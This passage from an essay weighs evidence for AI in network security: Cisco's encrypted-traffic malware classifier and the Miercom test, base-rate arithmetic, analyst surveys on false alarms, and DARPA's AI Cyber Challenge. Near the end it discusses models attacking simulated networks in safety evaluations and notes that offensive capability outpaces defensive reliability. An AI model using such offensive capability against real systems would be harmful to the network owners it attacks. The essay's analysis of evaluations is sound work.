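The labels also limit how far the result can be trusted. Anderson and colleagues removed the roughly 0.05% of company traffic that matched a list of known bad addresses and treated the rest as harmless, though they expected some malware to remain. The result at the strict setting depends on about 20 flows. A single infected laptop could have produced that many, in which case some of the alarms counted as false were correct. Nobody can reliably measure a false-alarm rate of 0.01% with labels that may be wrong about as often.

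In another experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on malware traffic from August and September 2015 and tested it on 18 malware families from the following eight months. It caught at least 95% of the flows from 17 families but only 78.5% from Dridex, which varied its handshakes. When they examined Dridex traffic by hand, they noticed that its servers often used self-signed certificates, which no outside authority has confirmed. They added this as a feature, and the detection rate rose to 97.9%.

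Choosing the feature after looking at the test cases is sensible engineering, but it makes 97.9% a poor forecast of results on the next unfamiliar family. The feature has also become harder to use, because TLS 1.3 encrypts the certificate.

Cisco's next test was much closer to real use. Its 2017 blog post, *Detecting Encrypted Malware Traffic Without Decryption*, describes training on 1.6 million flows from one company network and 324,771 malware flows recorded up to December 2016. The test used 2.6 million flows from a second company and 57,822 malware flows from the next two months. A random forest with all the features correctly classified 99.99% of the harmless flows and 85.80% of the malicious ones. Without the handshake features, and with an even higher threshold for raising an alarm, those figures fell to 98.95% and 69.81%.

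Goeckeler's "four nines" would fit the figure for harmless flows, but the figure for malware was 14 points lower. On the network with 100 malicious flows in a million, the full classifier would raise about 86 true alarms and 100 false ones a day. A rounded figure of 99.99% could be anything from 99.985% to 99.995%. The classifier would raise about 150 false alarms a day at the lower figure and 50 at the higher one, so between 36% and 63% of its alarms would be right.

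Testing on a new network and later malware did not destroy Cisco's result, although such changes did destroy the results of many academic models. Some doubt remains because the malware in both the training and test data came from the same sandbox service, and Cisco did not report a separate result without the Windows XP flows. The company data are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the test.

### What Cisco sold

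The product is a much larger system than the classifier in these tests. Rehak and Anderson, in *Securing Encrypted Traffic on Worldwide Scale*, describe a system that processes more than 10 billion records a day. About 70 algorithms first look for unusual behaviour and discard everything that seems normal. Hundreds of classifiers then examine the rest, and only one of them is based on the original research prototype. For unclear cases, the system groups flows by activity and collects evidence about a computer for up to several weeks. It also uses Cisco's knowledge of servers around the world, which would be a shortcut in a paper about recognising behaviour but is legitimate evidence in a product.

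Rehak and Anderson say that filtering in stages solves the base-rate problem, and a worked example shows how it could. Of a million flows, 100 are malicious. If a first stage discards 99% of the harmless flows and keeps 90% of the malicious ones, 9,999 harmless and 90 malicious flows remain. If a second stage then catches 99% of the malicious flows and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it raises 89 true alarms and 100 false ones. Together, these two unremarkable detectors reach a precision of 47%, compared with 1% for the second alone.

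The two-stage design works only if the stages make different mistakes. The first stage may flag a rare but harmless program because it is unusual, and the second may then wrongly flag it for the same reason. Whether this happens has to be measured, and Rehak and Anderson publish no false-alarm rate for the whole system.

Cisco also paid Miercom, a testing firm, for an outside test. *Encrypted Traffic Analytics Receives Miercom Performance Verified Certification* describes how Miercom sent malware along two network paths. Both had Cisco's monitoring software, and one also had the new Encrypted Traffic Analytics feature. With the feature, the system detected nearly two-thirds of malicious flows within five minutes, almost twice as many as without it, and all of them within three hours.

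The announcement does not report the number of false alarms, even though a device that flagged every flow would also have found 100% of the threats, and found them faster. The comparison does not show how the feature performs against rival products, because both paths used Cisco equipment. The announcement also contradicts itself about the benefit by stating both that the attacks would have gone undetected without the feature and that the feature detected them up to 36% faster than the other path did.

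The company published a fairly careful test of a component and a much weaker test of the product. The advertised accuracy was measured in a different place and under different conditions from those in which a customer would use the product. The product may well be good, and a buyer could find out by running it on their own network for a month and counting its errors.

### What analysts report

False alarms are hard to count because the people who handle them disagree about what a false alarm is. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for attacks. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raise false alarms, and two disagreed. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate. Another practitioner found one real threat in every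 100 alerts investigated, and a third found 50 in 200.

According to the interviews, most of these alarms were what one participant called benign triggers. The rule worked as intended, but the activity had an innocent explanation. One analyst described a customer that sold a drop table, probably a folding side table. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. Another common example was correct warnings about outdated versions of Java that companies had decided to keep.

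The Java warning would count as a success on a benchmark, but an analyst would consider it a waste of time. Whether such a warning is useful depends on what the organisation already knows about and tolerates, and recordings of its traffic don't contain that information.

The study provides little evidence about machine learning, since only two of the 20 people surveyed used tools based on it, but it describes the setting in which a new detector would have to work. Alahmadi and colleagues cite the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. A newly installed detection tool had flagged the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to headquarters, where nobody acted on it. The researchers suggest that the security team may have distrusted the tool, though this is a guess, since they did not interview the team.

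Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners about machine learning in 2021 and 2022 for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*. Fourteen had used or designed machine learning tools. The practitioners valued machine learning for finding subtle patterns that nobody could write a rule for. Their main complaint was false alarms, and one manager said that annoyed customers would throw a product out at once. Missed attacks bothered the practitioners less, partly because other tools might catch them.

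This preference makes sense given the base-rate calculation, but customers notice every false alarm and may never learn about a missed attack. A vendor can therefore please them by raising the alarm threshold, even though the tool will then miss more attacks. Only four of the 18 mentioned resistance to deliberate evasion as a reason for choosing a tool, although a detector has to work against people who are trying to evade it.

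Many of those interviewed wanted to keep conventional rules alongside machine learning. One researcher estimated that rules account for over 90% of detections in industry. The sample is small and Mink and colleagues do not claim it is representative, so the interviews are useful as a description of the job but not as a measurement.

A field study from April 2026 raises a doubt about the people who review alarms. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre (SOC) real alarms from their own network. The employees correctly judged whether an alarm pointed to a real problem in 83% of cases, but they could rarely give a correct reason. How good 83% is depends on how many of the alarms pointed to real problems. If five in six were false, calling every alarm false would also be right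 83% of the time.

The result matters for detectors because analysts' verdicts often serve as labels for training the next model and as the standard for evaluating the current one. If analysts are wrong in one case out of six, their errors affect the results of a trial on a live network, much as errors made in recording a benchmark affect the results of tests that use it.

A trial on a live network, run by someone other than the developer and reporting both false alarms and missed attacks, would settle whether claims about AI network defence can be trusted. The nearest examples in traffic research fall short. In the campus test of nPrintML, the labels came from a conventional detector, and AlignTraffic's developers ran their own trial on private data.

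### Results that anyone can check

Claims about AI in security now often concern general language models working as agents that read code, run programs, look at the result and try again. The history of traffic classification is a poor guide to these systems if the evidence for them is of a different kind.

ET-BERT's score depended on labels that nobody could check by looking at an encrypted packet. An agent that reports a flaw in a program, however, can supply an input that makes the program crash. Anyone can run the program with that input, and a crash shows that the flaw is real, whatever the model saw in training.

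The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, required proof, which the older classifiers that labelled single functions "vulnerable" or "safe" did not provide. In the final, held in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that searched widely used open-source software without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in the software. To score, a system had to produce an input that triggered a flaw or a patch that removed it without breaking the program. Wrong submissions reduced a team's score.

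DARPA reported that the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11 of them. These 18 are the most convincing part of the result because there was no answer key for them that a system could have learned.

The competition's other results are open to some doubt. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. The totals combine the results of seven systems, while a buyer would have only one. A patch can pass every available test and still be wrong, and OpenAI's audits of two programming benchmarks found that the tests are sometimes faulty. These are reasons to discount the numbers somewhat, but a working exploit is still a real result, unlike the 97.4% accuracy produced by the per-packet split.

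The competition also does not show that AI can defend a network. Its systems examined software that did not change, faced no attacker who changed tactics in response, and did not have to pick out 100 malicious events among a million harmless ones.

Similar limits apply when model developers or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, let a model attack a simulated network. Success is easy to confirm, for example when the model retrieves a file it should not have been able to reach, but how much it means depends on the simulation. If no defenders are active and setting off alarms has no consequences, success shows that the model can carry out the steps of an attack, but not that it could do so unnoticed in a company with a competent security team.

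Attack and defence also need different levels of reliability. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts to break into a system. If the attempts are independent, ten of them give a 97% chance of at least one success, and the attacker knows at once which attempt worked. A monitoring system cannot retry in this way. It must classify nearly all of a million flows correctly, and its operators may never find out which attacks it missed. A model can therefore be dangerous in attacks long before it is reliable enough for monitoring, and good results in attack tests are weak evidence that a defensive product built on the same model will work.

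At a tenth of a cent per flow, having a language model read a million flows a day would cost $1,000 a day. It would be more natural to have a cheaper filter raise alarms and send only those to the model. Testing that arrangement would require measuring how many false alarms the model removes and how many real ones it wrongly dismisses, which neither a traffic benchmark nor a hacking exercise does.

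### Two ways to be wrong

A company that believes an inflated score may buy the wrong product or, worse, weaken its other defences because it trusts the new one. The opposite mistake is to reject a useful tool because the field has exaggerated before, as in some of the public reaction to Cisco's announcement.

On a security mailing list in June 2017, Dave Aitel wrote that a detector that was 99% effective would flood its users with false positives, and that even 99.99% would be useless on a network. Holz (2017) replied that the 99% referred to accuracy, and pointed to the technical report's separate results at a fixed false discovery rate. Aitel was right to be suspicious of the 99% claim, but the false-alarm rate in Cisco's own test that year was about 0.01%, a hundred times lower than the 1% a reader might infer from it.

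Whether 99.99% accuracy is useless depends on the base rate, the share of flows that are malicious, which neither Cisco's slogan nor Aitel's criticism included. With 100 malicious flows in a million, nearly half of the classifier's alarms would be correct. With one in a million, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct, and Aitel's criticism would be fair.

Dismissing a claim about AI does more harm when the evidence can be checked directly. If a system finds real flaws in widely used software for a few hundred dollars, attackers can use a similar system, and defenders who wait for the technology's reputation to improve leave those flaws for attackers to find. The failure of models that were supposed to read ciphertext is no reason to doubt a crash that anyone can reproduce. Likewise, an impressive result in finding software flaws should not make anyone more confident in a traffic detector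 just because it is also marketed as AI.

### Questions to put to a claim

A vendor that has done the work should be able to answer most of these questions in a sentence or two.

- How many false alarms a day would it raise on this network, and how many attacks would it miss? Miercom's test of the Cisco product found every threat, but the announcement has no figure for false alarms.
- What did the test data have in common with the training data? In ET-BERT's single-packet test, it was the connections themselves.
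- Did the attacks and the harmless traffic come from the same place? In Cisco's first study, Windows XP was a sign of malware because the sandbox ran it.
- Who decided what counts as an attack? In Cisco's data, "harmless" meant that the address was not on a blacklist.
- What does a trivial method score on the same data? Counting packets was enough to beat the Kitsune intrusion detector.
- Is the system in the test the one for sale? Cisco's published accuracy belongs to a classifier that became one of hundreds in the product.
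- What happens when an attacker changes the feature that is easiest to change? The Heartbleed detector failed as soon as the attacker closed the connection each time.
- How old are the results? On QUIC traffic, accuracy declined within weeks.
- Can an outsider confirm even one result without the developer's help? For a software flaw, running the program is enough. For ET-BERT's score on whole flows, outsiders cannot obtain the original input.
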